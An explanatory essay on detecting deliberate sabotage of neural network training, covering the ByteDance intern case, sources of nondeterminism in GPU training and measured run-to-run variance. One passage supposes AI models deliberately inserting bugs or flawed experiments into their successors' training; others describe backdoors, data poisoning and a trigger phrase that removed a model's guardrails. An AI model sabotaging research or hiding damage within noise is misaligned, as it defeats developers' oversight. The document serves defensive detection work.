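# Detecting deliberate sabotage in nondeterministic neural network training

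## Training runs, randomness and what counts as sabotage

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run is one complete execution of the procedure that sets those weights. Sabotage of a training run is deliberate interference meant to make the model worse, or different from what its developer intended. Sabotage is hard to recognise because training often goes badly without it. Two runs of the same network rarely give the same result, and runs that occupy thousands of processors for weeks also suffer from faulty chips and mistakes in code. A saboteur can therefore cause damage that looks like random variation or an accidental fault.

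### The ByteDance case

On 19 October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training. In Futurism's translation, ByteDance said the interference affected a research project of the commercial technology team but not formal commercial projects, the online business or its large models. The company had dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university. It called the circulating damage figures "seriously exaggerated" but did not disclose the true amount, as Lv noted in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

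Those figures came from social media. A message in several WeChat groups put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training) and tens of millions of dollars. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported further allegations that the intern had injected code and altered parameters on a group of machines, then sat in meetings about the resulting trouble while "pretending to be clueless". A commenter under ByteDance's own post claimed that the team had lost several months of research. ByteDance did not confirm any of these claims.

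A report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, which Wu summarised for the technology site TechNode, falls between the statement and the rumours. According to Jiemian, the intern was a doctoral student angry about how the team shared out its resources. He or she reportedly exploited a vulnerability connected with Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, to put destructive code into the team's shared models. Jiemian said that training became unstable and fell short of expectations, and that the company's machine learning engineers could not find out why. The engineers' failure to find the cause matters most here, but it rests on one outlet's reporting.

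ByteDance then sued the former intern, asking for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company alleged tampering in June and July, whereas an insider had told Lv that the incident happened at the end of June. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case, as Chen reported in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. Such a large claim against an intern is unusual. ByteDance declined to comment on it, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). These reports cover the filing of the suit, not a judgment, so the details in the suit remain ByteDance's allegations.

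The public record therefore shows only that ByteDance concluded one of its own people had damaged training on purpose, and was confident enough to sue. Neither Wu nor Rogelberg nor Lv explains how the company traced the trouble to a person or ruled out an ordinary fault.

### What happens in a training run

Training repeats one small operation, the step, many thousands of times. The program takes a batch, which is a small group of examples from the training data, and runs it through the network with the current weights to get predictions. This is the forward pass. It compares the predictions with the right answers and computes the loss, an error measure that is higher the worse the predictions are. Working backwards through the network, it then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves every weight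 a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

Here w(t) stands for the weights at step t, g(t) for the gradient averaged over the batch, and η for the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. The optimizer is the part of the program that applies this rule. Most optimizers for large models also use running averages of past gradients to smooth the updates.

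Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a small disturbance at step 1,000 changes the starting point of every later step. Engineers mostly follow a run through its loss curve. A healthy curve falls steeply at first and then slowly, fluctuating throughout. Sudden upward jumps, called loss spikes, sometimes occur even in runs that nobody has sabotaged.

Training a large model on one GPU would take far too long, so engineers divide the work. In the most common arrangement, many GPUs, or groups of GPUs, each hold a copy of the whole model. Each GPU or group computes a gradient on its own slice of the batch. They then average their gradients over the network and apply the same update to every copy. If the model is too big for one GPU, engineers also split its layers, or the arithmetic within a layer, across several.

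Because gradients are averaged across copies, comparing the copies' weights cannot reveal a faulty gradient from one of them. If one copy in a thousand returns a wrong gradient, the average is wrong by a thousandth of that error. All thousand copies apply the same average, so their weights still agree.

The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which engineers can resume or repeat the run. Besides the weights, a full checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running averages, the position in the training data and the state of the random number generator. Developers save checkpoints mainly to avoid restarting from the beginning when a machine fails. An investigator can later use the same files to go back to a point before the problem began.

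### Randomness by design and randomness by accident

Some of the randomness in training, called algorithmic randomness, is deliberate. The program draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the order of the data. It may also switch off random parts of the network during training so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one of them. A number called the seed determines all these pseudo-random choices, so anyone who has the recorded seed can reproduce them.

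Two training runs with the same code, data, seed and settings can still produce different results. This nondeterminism arises chiefly because computers round their results and the order in which thousands of processors add up numbers can change from one run to the next, and fixing the seed does not control that order. Run-to-run variance is the spread of results over repeated runs, whether it comes from seeded randomness or nondeterminism.

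An engineer who suspects sabotage can rerun training with the recorded seed, which rules out random differences in the starting weights or data order as a reason for the two runs to differ. But with ordinary nondeterminism, the second run will not match the first exactly even if nobody interfered, so a mismatch on its own is not evidence of sabotage. A mismatch would be meaningful under deterministic training, in which healthy hardware repeats the same computation bit for bit, but engineers have to set that up in advance.

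### Five explanations for a disappointing run

When a training run produces a worse model than its developers expected, there are five broad explanations, and each implies a different likely result if the engineers try again.

| Explanation | What happened | What to expect from a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | An unlucky draw of starting weights or data order, or tiny computing differences that grew | A new seed usually gives a more typical result |
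| Bad design choice | Engineers picked a setting or a mix of data that trains poorly | The shortfall returns with most seeds |
| Software bug | The code does something its author did not mean | The shortfall returns wherever the same code runs, though some bugs appear only under particular timing or load |
| Hardware fault | A chip fails or computes wrongly, sometimes with no error signal (silent data corruption) | The trouble goes away once the work moves to healthy machines |
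| Sabotage | Someone brought about a bad setting, a bug or a fault on purpose | The same as for whatever the saboteur imitated |

The last row, sabotage, differs from the others. Chance, design, bugs and faults describe what went wrong with the computation, while sabotage describes why the cause was there. An investigator can find the exact line of code that spoiled a run and still not know whether its author was careless or hostile, since the line would be the same in both cases. Finding the mechanism is mostly technical work, but establishing intent takes other evidence, such as access records and the history of who changed the code.

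Every large project has bugs and questionable settings, so an engineer who blamed sabotage for every weak run would nearly always be wrong. It is usually reasonable to suspect ordinary mistakes first, but doing so makes it easier for a patient saboteur to go unnoticed.

### Making a model worse, or making it serve someone else

In an essay, Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divides attacks on a model's integrity by their aim. Model sabotage means degrading the model by making it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation or more expensive to run. Model subversion means embedding particular malicious behaviour, such as a systematic political bias, a backdoor (behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on) or a secret loyalty that leads the model to work for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. Because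 "sabotage" ordinarily covers both aims, "degradation" and "subversion" are clearer terms.

Run-to-run variance hides degradation much better than it hides subversion. Suppose a model's honest runs average 70 points on a test, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. Sabotage that lowers the score by one point would turn an average run into a 69. About one in six honest runs would score 69 or lower, so the result would give no reason to investigate. Detection is even harder for a developer who can afford to train the full-size model only once, because there are no comparable runs to judge the result against.

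A backdoor is hard to find because it can lie dormant through every test. Once somebody has found it, random variation is no longer a serious explanation, since luck in the starting weights does not produce a model that drops its safety guardrails at one specific phrase. The backdoor could still be an accident. Banerjee describes how the prompt "!Pliny" was enough to remove the guardrails of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its training data from the social network X were full of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) by a researcher who posts under that name, and Banerjee knows of no evidence that the researcher planted them to create a backdoor.

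Banerjee nevertheless rates degradation as somewhat easier to detect than subversion, because developers monitor performance and run benchmarks (standardised tests). Banerjee and Aarne (2026) go further in *AI Integrity*, a longer report on the same threats, and call degradation relatively straightforward to detect. They point out that if an attacker adds random noise to a model's weights, loss rises sharply, which stands out against the checkpoints and loss values that developers routinely log.

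This is convincing for large or sudden damage, but much less so for a small shortfall that was there from the first step, because the loss curve then has no break in it. To see that the curve is too high, the developer needs a reference run that is believed to be clean, and has to know how much clean runs differ from each other. Banerjee concedes in his essay that some attacks could hurt a model in real use without changing its benchmark scores, and that even when a score drops, the source may be hard to find. He also suspects that developers in a hurry skip checks they could make. If Jiemian's account of ByteDance is right, the engineers there easily noticed the poor results but struggled to find the cause.

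### Who could interfere, and where

Insiders have the most direct route to sabotage because they hold legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. Banerjee and Aarne judge them moderately likely to attempt an attack, with criminal law as some deterrent. Senior executives can often override security controls, while junior engineers handle the training code and data every day and attract less notice. The ByteDance intern did not need seniority, and an industry source told Lv that the case exposed weak permission isolation, the practice of limiting which systems each member of staff can change.

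Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states as the most likely attackers. A state can break in over the network, compromise a supplier or recruit an insider, so the two groups can overlap. A US jury has convicted a former Google software engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He stole documents and did not tamper with training, so the case is evidence only about access and motive. Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist groups, whose limited skills would probably confine them to crude attacks on public data.

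A supplier could also sabotage a run. Few developers write all their own software or own every machine they use, so a cloud operator or the maintainer of a popular library can affect a run without joining the company.

AI models are the newest potential saboteurs. Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to write research code and generate training data for their successors. The company writes that, in the worst case, these models might deliberately insert bugs or design flawed experiments, making the next generation less safe. An AI agent in this role has roughly the same access as an insider. It also makes unintentional mistakes in the same code, so deliberate ones are harder to identify.

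All of these actors need a way to reach the run. Training data is the most exposed point, since much of it comes from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Changing the training code or settings usually requires access to the developer's systems. Outsiders can also get in through software libraries. In February 2024, an account using the name "Jia Tan" introduced a backdoor into xz, a common compression utility for Linux, as a reader recalled in the comments under *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (Schneier, 2025). Anyone who makes, ships or operates the machines can tamper with the hardware. An attacker could also leave the run alone and replace the finished weights with a doctored set, but comparing the file's fingerprint, a short checksum, with a trusted record would expose the swap.

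Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoned data as the main route for both aims. They exclude bugs and inefficiencies in training infrastructure from their scope, though they call such attacks "quite plausible". This priority looks doubtful for degradation. As they acknowledge, someone who poisons public data cannot know whether it will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Code in the training loop runs at every step, and whoever changes it can predict the effect far better. Honest failures are also most common in code and hardware, so investigators may readily take deliberate damage there for an accident.

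## Where nondeterminism in large training runs comes from

Some nondeterminism remains even when the seed is fixed. It begins with rounding in individual additions and enters at every level of the system, from a single processor to the network connecting thousands of them. Engineers know how to remove most of it, but each source needs its own fix.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no exact binary form, so the computer stores the nearest values it can represent and rounds again after each addition. The same three numbers then have two different sums:

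(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.30000000000000004 + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6

In the first line, the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 rounds up, and the excess remains after the next addition. In the second line, the storage errors of 0.2 and 0.3 cancel, so their sum is exactly 0.5. The two results differ by about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, the gap between adjacent double-precision numbers near 0.6.

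The error is worse when numbers of very different sizes are added. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸. In single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, the answer is 0 because the small number is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives the correct 10⁻⁶. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that adding four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different answers, although the true sum is zero.

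Much of the arithmetic in training large language models (LLMs) uses an even coarser format, bfloat16, which keeps only 8 significant binary digits. The next number it can hold after 1 is about 1.008. Programs usually keep running totals in single precision to reduce rounding error, but the totals still depend on the order of addition.

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time. Rounding therefore makes two runs differ only if something changes the order of the additions.

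### Inside a single GPU

A GPU computes on a hundred or more cores at once. Suppose 100 cores each hold one number and the program has to add them up. One fast method is the atomic add, in which each core adds its number to a shared total as soon as the number is ready. The hardware guarantees that each number is added once, but the order depends on which cores finish first, and small timing differences can change that from run to run.

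GPUs are not inherently random. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit. Most kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, avoid atomic adds by computing each sum on a single core or by combining partial sums in a fixed order. According to the lab, the forward pass of a typical language model contains no atomic adds.

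The backward pass, which only training needs, is different. Its operations include scatter-add, which adds many values into positions given by a list of indices and often relies on atomic adds. If a common word occurs 500 times in a batch, for example, 500 contributions to the gradient may have to be added to the same row of the model's word table. In *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of faulty GPUs at ByteDance, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured scatter-add and found that its outputs spread up to roughly 0.003 either side of their mean. Fixing the order of addition eliminated the spread.

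Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the others, has the same problem. In its backward pass, many cores contribute to the same piece of the gradient, and by default they add their contributions in whatever order they finish. FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, has a deterministic mode that makes the cores wait and add their contributions in a fixed order. Qiang and colleagues report that this waiting cuts the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

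Parallel threads can also make runs differ despite a fixed seed. If several threads draw from one random number generator, the seed fixes the sequence of numbers but not which thread gets which number. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning*, traced this problem to dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. In the worst case they saw, two runs of the same program with the same global seed produced image classifiers that scored 28% and 48% on deliberately altered images. They fixed this with a generator that gives consistent numbers regardless of how the threads interleave.

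Kernel choice is another source of nondeterminism. GPU libraries hold several kernels for the same operation, each fastest for certain matrix shapes. With automatic tuning switched on, the program times some of these and keeps the fastest. Timings fluctuate, so two runs can end up with different kernels. One kernel may complete each sum on a single core, while a split-K kernel divides each sum among several cores and adds the pieces afterwards. Both kernels are correct, but their results can differ slightly because they round differently.

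The remedy is to turn the tuning off and lock the choice, as Zheng and colleagues do. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, goes a little further. According to its *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025), it avoids split-K in certain kernels so that results stay the same when the batch size or the division of work changes. This usually slows training only slightly because, as Qiang and colleagues note, large batches keep the GPU busy without split-K.

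Locking the kernel on one type of GPU does not make a run reproducible on another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100, computed different outputs from the same language model because NVIDIA's library used different kernels on each. The paper's own kernels gave bit-identical results for the model's linear layers on three generations of GPU, so the problem is solvable. But few training systems use such kernels, so an investigator who replays an old run on newer GPUs should expect a mismatch.

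### Between machines

The copies of a model average their gradients using an operation called all-reduce, which adds the gradients and gives every copy the total. If four GPUs hold the values a, b, c and d, they compute ((a + b) + c) + d when they pass a running total around a ring, and (a + b) + (c + d) when they add in pairs, as in a tree. With thousands of GPUs, there are far more ways to group the sum.

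NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, makes this choice automatically. When a job runs, it inspects the network and picks a pattern, such as a ring or a tree, and a number of parallel channels that are likely to be fastest. If a network card fails or a link slows down, NCCL may detect a different topology and add the gradients in a different order. This changes the arithmetic even though the code and settings are the same.

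Zheng and colleagues measured the effect by running one training configuration on five network topologies for about 100 steps. The losses on the other four differed from the first topology's by roughly −0.005 to 0.01. These differences are small compared with a large loss spike, but large enough to hide a subtle fault. Checking two runs' configuration files therefore cannot establish that the runs were comparable, because the relevant change may be in the network topology.

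ByteDance addresses this source of nondeterminism by keeping the communication pattern and the number of channels fixed, whatever the state of the network. Its system also records the order of messages during training so that a later replay can follow it. For mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the system must also send out and gather the tokens in a fixed order.

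Some recent NVIDIA systems can add gradients deterministically inside the network switch, which removes some of the nondeterminism. Zheng and colleagues caution that communication over RDMA, the direct memory transfer that links separate machines in most large clusters, is inherently nondeterministic, so software has to impose the order.

### Changing the number of GPUs

When engineers suspect that something has gone wrong in a job on several thousand GPUs, the obvious check is to repeat it on a smaller cluster, because a full-size repeat would be expensive and stop other work. Moving to a smaller cluster changes the computation in more ways than any of the sources discussed so far.

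Consider first a layer that is split across several GPUs, an arrangement called tensor parallelism. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, set out why the number of GPUs matters. In some layers, each of C GPUs holds a slice of the input X and the matching slice of the weights W, and the layer's output is a sum over the GPUs:

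XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

Say the full sum has eight terms, p₁ to p₈. With two GPUs, each adds four terms in sequence and the two totals are then combined:

(((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄) + (((p₅ + p₆) + p₇) + p₈)

With four GPUs, each adds two terms, and a ring might combine the totals like this:

(((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + (p₅ + p₆)) + (p₇ + p₈)

Each arrangement can be perfectly repeatable and still disagree with the other. The solution that Zhang and colleagues propose is to fix one binary tree of additions in advance:

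((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈))

Two GPUs can each compute half of this tree, and four can each add one pair of terms, without changing how the additions are grouped. In a text-generation test with fixed seeds, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B ran under 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size. With ordinary kernels, it gave 12 different answers to each problem from a mathematics competition, one per combination. With the fixed tree and kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, all 12 answers to each problem were the same.

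The number of model copies also matters. If engineers halve the number of copies but leave each copy's share of the data alone, they halve the batch. The gradient is then averaged over fewer examples, which changes the training procedure as well as the rounding. Engineers can avoid this by giving each remaining copy twice the work. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a language model built so that outsiders can audit its training, kept the batch at 4,718,592 tokens per step in tests on one to six machines. Even with a fixed batch, the order of the sum across copies has to stay the same, because a different order can change the rounding.

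Finally, training software adapts to the size of the cluster. It may divide the model differently, or fuse several operations into one kernel at one scale and not at another. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training configuration on 128 healthy GPUs, on 64 healthy GPUs, and on 64 GPUs including one faulty GPU. Moving between 128 and 64 healthy GPUs shifted the loss more than the faulty GPU did, which they attribute to these software choices.

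If engineers rerun a suspect 128-GPU job on 64 GPUs and the loss differs, the change of scale is enough to explain the difference, so it doesn't show that the original job was faulty. Ignoring any difference smaller than the usual effect of scale would also hide a fault whose effect is that small. A saboteur would benefit from the same ambiguity, because the difference would always have an innocent explanation.

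The finding comes from one pair of cluster sizes over about 100 steps, and other faulty GPUs do far more damage or far less. The plotted differences are also puzzlingly large, ranging from about −1.5 to 1.0 in loss, more than a hundred times the range for network topology. This suggests that something besides the order of addition changed, possibly the batch, but Zheng and colleagues do not say how they divided the data at each scale. Whatever the reason, the smaller job is a poor standard for judging the larger one during an incident.

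A fairer test compares two jobs of equal size, one on the suspect machines and one on machines known to be good. The two 64-GPU runs made this comparison, and the faulty GPU did stand out. The test works when the fault is in the machine itself, but not when it is in code that runs only at full scale, because both small jobs would then show no fault. ByteDance's own diagnosis tool keeps the layout inside each model copy unchanged and varies only the number of copies it compares.

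### When the model writes its own training data

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, uses text that exists before the run begins. It also usually keeps one batch size throughout, so the same kernels run at every step. The vLLM project (2025), which makes open-source software for running language models, therefore considers the numerical mismatches of inference largely avoidable in pretraining.

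Reinforcement learning, which developers use later in training to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, is more exposed to nondeterminism than earlier stages. The model generates answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model generates its own training data, any nondeterminism in inference (running the model to produce text) also affects the training run.

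Inference varies mainly because servers process requests in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the kernels divide their sums differently for different batch sizes. For instance, computing one row of a matrix product alone can give a different result from computing it with 2,047 others. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always choosing its most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

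Nondeterminism has causes besides batch size. *Vosti* (2026) points out that an inference server may split a long prompt into pieces, or discard stored intermediate results and recompute them, and either can change the outcome. Correct kernels therefore don't guarantee reproducible results if the surrounding software passes data to them differently from run to run.

In ordinary training, a rounding difference changes a gradient slightly, but in reinforcement learning it can also change a token the model generates. The rest of the answer may then change too and receive a different score. As a result, even if an investigator restarts from a checkpoint with the recorded seed, the model may train on different text. Saving the original answers lets the investigator replay the weight updates, but it does not show whether the model would have generated those answers again.

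A second problem arises because developers normally use one program to generate answers and another to train. Both hold the same weights, but they compute slightly different probabilities. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update is:

w ← w + η · average of [ R(a) · ∇ log p_train(a) ], over answers a drawn from p_gen

Here R(a) is the score of answer a, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and p_train and p_gen are the probabilities that the training and generating programs assign to the answer. The update moves the weights towards a higher expected score if the two probabilities are equal, but corrects for the wrong distribution of answers if they differ. The gap can also grow over a long answer. An error of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, would compound to a factor of about 60 over 4,096 tokens, although in practice many errors cancel.

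Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this mismatch left in place. Around step 318, the loss spiked and the reward collapsed. Training went smoothly when the developers either made the two programs agree to the last bit or applied importance weighting, which multiplies each term by p_train(a)/p_gen(a) so that answers the generator produces too often count for less. An engineer looking for sabotage would investigate a spike and collapse like this, even though nobody had tampered with the run.

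Zhang and colleagues found a milder effect. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, and it solved 73% of them on the first attempt with bit-identical programs, 68% with kernels invariant only to batch size, and 60% with ordinary kernels. They do not report the spread over repeated runs for this comparison, so some of the difference could be luck. The evidence that they removed the mismatch altogether is stronger, because they checked it token by token.

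Several groups have since worked to make this practical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) brought the batch-independent kernels to SGLang, another popular inference program, and vLLM combined them with the training library TorchTitan for bit-exact reinforcement learning. *CoRun* (2026) uses a simpler method, padding every group of requests to the same size during generation so that ordinary kernels always receive inputs of the same shape. *LLM-42* (2026) runs the fast kernels, then checks their output and rolls back where it differs.

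In one test in *LLM-42*, the batch-independent matrix kernel ran 63% slower than NVIDIA's standard one. *LLM-42* suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic inference is still mostly used for debugging and verification. Many reinforcement learning runs therefore probably still contain this source of variation.

### How a tiny difference becomes a different model

A discrepancy in the sixteenth decimal place, or even the seventh, carries forward from step to step and can grow. It would be harmless if it stayed the same size.

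Imagine two runs whose weights differ at step t by a small amount d(t) in one direction. Under the simple update rule for ordinary training, with learning rate η, the difference after the next step is approximately:

d(t+1) ≈ (1 − η · c) · d(t)

Here c is the curvature of the loss in that direction. In a gently curved valley, c is positive and the factor lies between −1 and 1, so both runs move towards the same minimum and the difference shrinks. On a ridge, c is negative and the factor is greater than 1, so the runs move apart. The difference also grows when η · c exceeds 2, because the valley is then so steep that each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

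A difference that grows by 1% per step compounds to about 440 million times its original size in 2,000 steps, so one part in a billion becomes nearly a half. In real runs, the growth rate varies, and the approximation breaks down once the two sets of weights are far apart. Some differences also jump suddenly. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding error can send a token to a different expert when two experts' scores are nearly tied.

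In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier under deterministic conditions, then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by a single bit, the smallest change the format allows. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three (41.27% against 30.85%). By the end of training, both models had reached about 90%.

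The final scores were close, but runs that diverge in this way produce different models. When Summers and Dinneen allowed nondeterminism only in a low-level GPU library, pairs of finished models disagreed on 10.5% of test images, almost the same rate as pairs with entirely different starting weights. Variation that began only after 50 of the 500 passes spread final accuracy nearly as much as variation from the start, so the early steps were not especially fragile.

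In single-layer models, by contrast, the loss has no ridges, and a one-bit change left the whole course of training close to the original, as the formula predicts. The experiments used small networks, so the measured rates do not apply to a large language model, but the mechanism should apply to any deep network trained by repeated small updates.

Because training amplifies small differences, the eventual size of a difference is a poor guide to its cause. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs in which a bug corrupted a few rows of the model's word table. The loss matched that of a correct run exactly at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. In ByteDance's topology test, harmless changes in the network produced loss differences hundreds of times larger, though over more steps and perhaps with a different model.

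An engineer who looked only at the size of the gap would worry about the network and dismiss the bug, so Zhou and colleagues separate the variation that engineers can control, such as seeds, kernel choice and communication order, from whatever remains once those are fixed. They treat any remaining variation as a possible bug, however small.

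## How much repeated runs differ, and how small an effect can be noticed

Unless engineers have removed every source of nondeterminism, they have to judge a suspect run by its results. To do that, they need to know the average score of clean runs and the standard deviation around it. They can measure both directly by training the same model many times. Researchers have done this thoroughly for small image classifiers but only patchily for mid-sized language models. Nobody appears to have published repeated runs of a frontier model.

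### Image classifiers

Pham, Qian and colleagues trained six image classifiers 16 times per setting for their 2020 paper *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*. Four of the 16 runs of one network, LeNet5, scored below 20%, while the best reached 99.0%. Even with failed runs like these excluded, two runs of the same network could differ by 10.8 percentage points.

They then fixed every seed, leaving only numerical causes of variation. Sixteen runs of a larger network still scored from 77.3% to 80.2% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. If scores follow a normal distribution, that 2.9-point range implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Accuracy on camels alone ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. Those percentages match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so much of the range may come from testing each model on very few camels.

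In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 84% of the 901 researchers and practitioners who responded were unaware or unsure that software and hardware alone could make training runs differ. Pham and colleagues also checked 225 papers, and only about a fifth of them included repeated training runs.

Summers and Dinneen trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with ten categories, and measured each source of variation separately, with 100 runs for each. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.23 when only the random distortions applied to the training images varied. With every seed fixed, nondeterminism in a GPU library still produced a standard deviation of 0.22 points.

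All four sources together gave a standard deviation of 0.26. If they had acted independently, their variances would have added up to give a standard deviation of about 0.47. The variances don't add up because once one small difference has changed a run's course, a second changes little. Even the one-bit change to a starting weight produced nearly the full spread. A small language model showed the same pattern.

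An engineer who reruns a job with the recorded seed but ordinary GPU libraries should expect about as much variation as with a new seed.

These disturbances change which model comes out of training, but not how good such models are on average. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also found that tiny early perturbations lead otherwise identical runs to different solutions. In their experiments, runs quickly became less sensitive as training went on, whereas Summers and Dinneen did not find the early steps especially fragile. But the two teams measured different things, since Kwok and colleagues compared the networks themselves and Summers and Dinneen compared the networks' scores. In either case, a saboteur who wants a worse model has to lower the average quality, and statistical tests can look for that drop.

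Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, asked how much of the spread in accuracy between runs reflects real differences in quality. He trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy on the usual 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan also split the test images into two halves. Runs in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage hardly carried over to new images.

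The explanation is that each run gets some of the borderline images right and others wrong, almost as if it tossed a separate coin for each. If these errors are independent, the variance of the test score is:

variance = (1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Here n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. Any variance beyond this amount reflects real differences between the models. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation due to these differences was only 0.033 points after 64 passes through the training data. After four passes, he estimated it at 0.52 points, close to the 0.56 he observed.

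A developer can therefore reduce the noise by enlarging the test set, without training anything again. By the same formula, a test of 100,000 similar images would cut the standard deviation from 0.149 to about 0.06 points, so the developer could notice an effect less than half as large. Jordan found exceptions when training is unstable and when the test data differ in kind from the training data. Language models are often tested on material unlike most of their training text, so a larger test set may help less for them.

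### Language models

Language models cost far more to train, so the studies have fewer runs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) report the largest set of repeats at a realistic size in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each on 210 billion tokens. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed for the starting weights. Across benchmarks, the standard deviation of the final scores ranged from 0.12 to 2.04 points, with the highest on a benchmark of only 100 questions.

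Smaller studies found similar results. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a baseline model. Single tests varied more, and on a grammar benchmark the apparent effect of the method under study ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that randomness alone could change accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

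Loss is usually steadier than benchmark scores because it averages over many predictions instead of counting right and wrong answers. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model when both the starting weights and the data order varied. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072. Each figure comes from five runs and is uncertain by about a third, but the pattern matches what Summers and Dinneen found.

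*Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) comes closer to isolating nondeterminism because it repeated language-model runs with the same nominal seed and settings. Each repeat's final loss was within 0.0029 of the original's. The paper repeated each setting only once, so its results show the rough size of the effect but little about rare large differences.

The published repeated runs closest to frontier pretraining are in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a comparison of ways to train in a 4-bit number format. Two NVIDIA models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-H 8B, were each trained three times, on one trillion tokens per run. The largest gap between any two runs of the same model was 0.03% to 0.06% of the loss, or about 0.001 for a loss near 2. Frontier developers train larger models on many times more text, and any such figures they have are not public.

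It is unclear whether the spread keeps shrinking as models grow. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that loss estimates became less noisy with larger models and more training, but it isolated the effect of the seed only in a 50-million-parameter model. In that model, a high learning rate or a small batch made the spread up to three times larger. The spread also depends on the training text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports much more variation between seeds on one collection of web text than on another. A standard deviation measured for one training recipe is therefore only a rough guide to the standard deviation for another.

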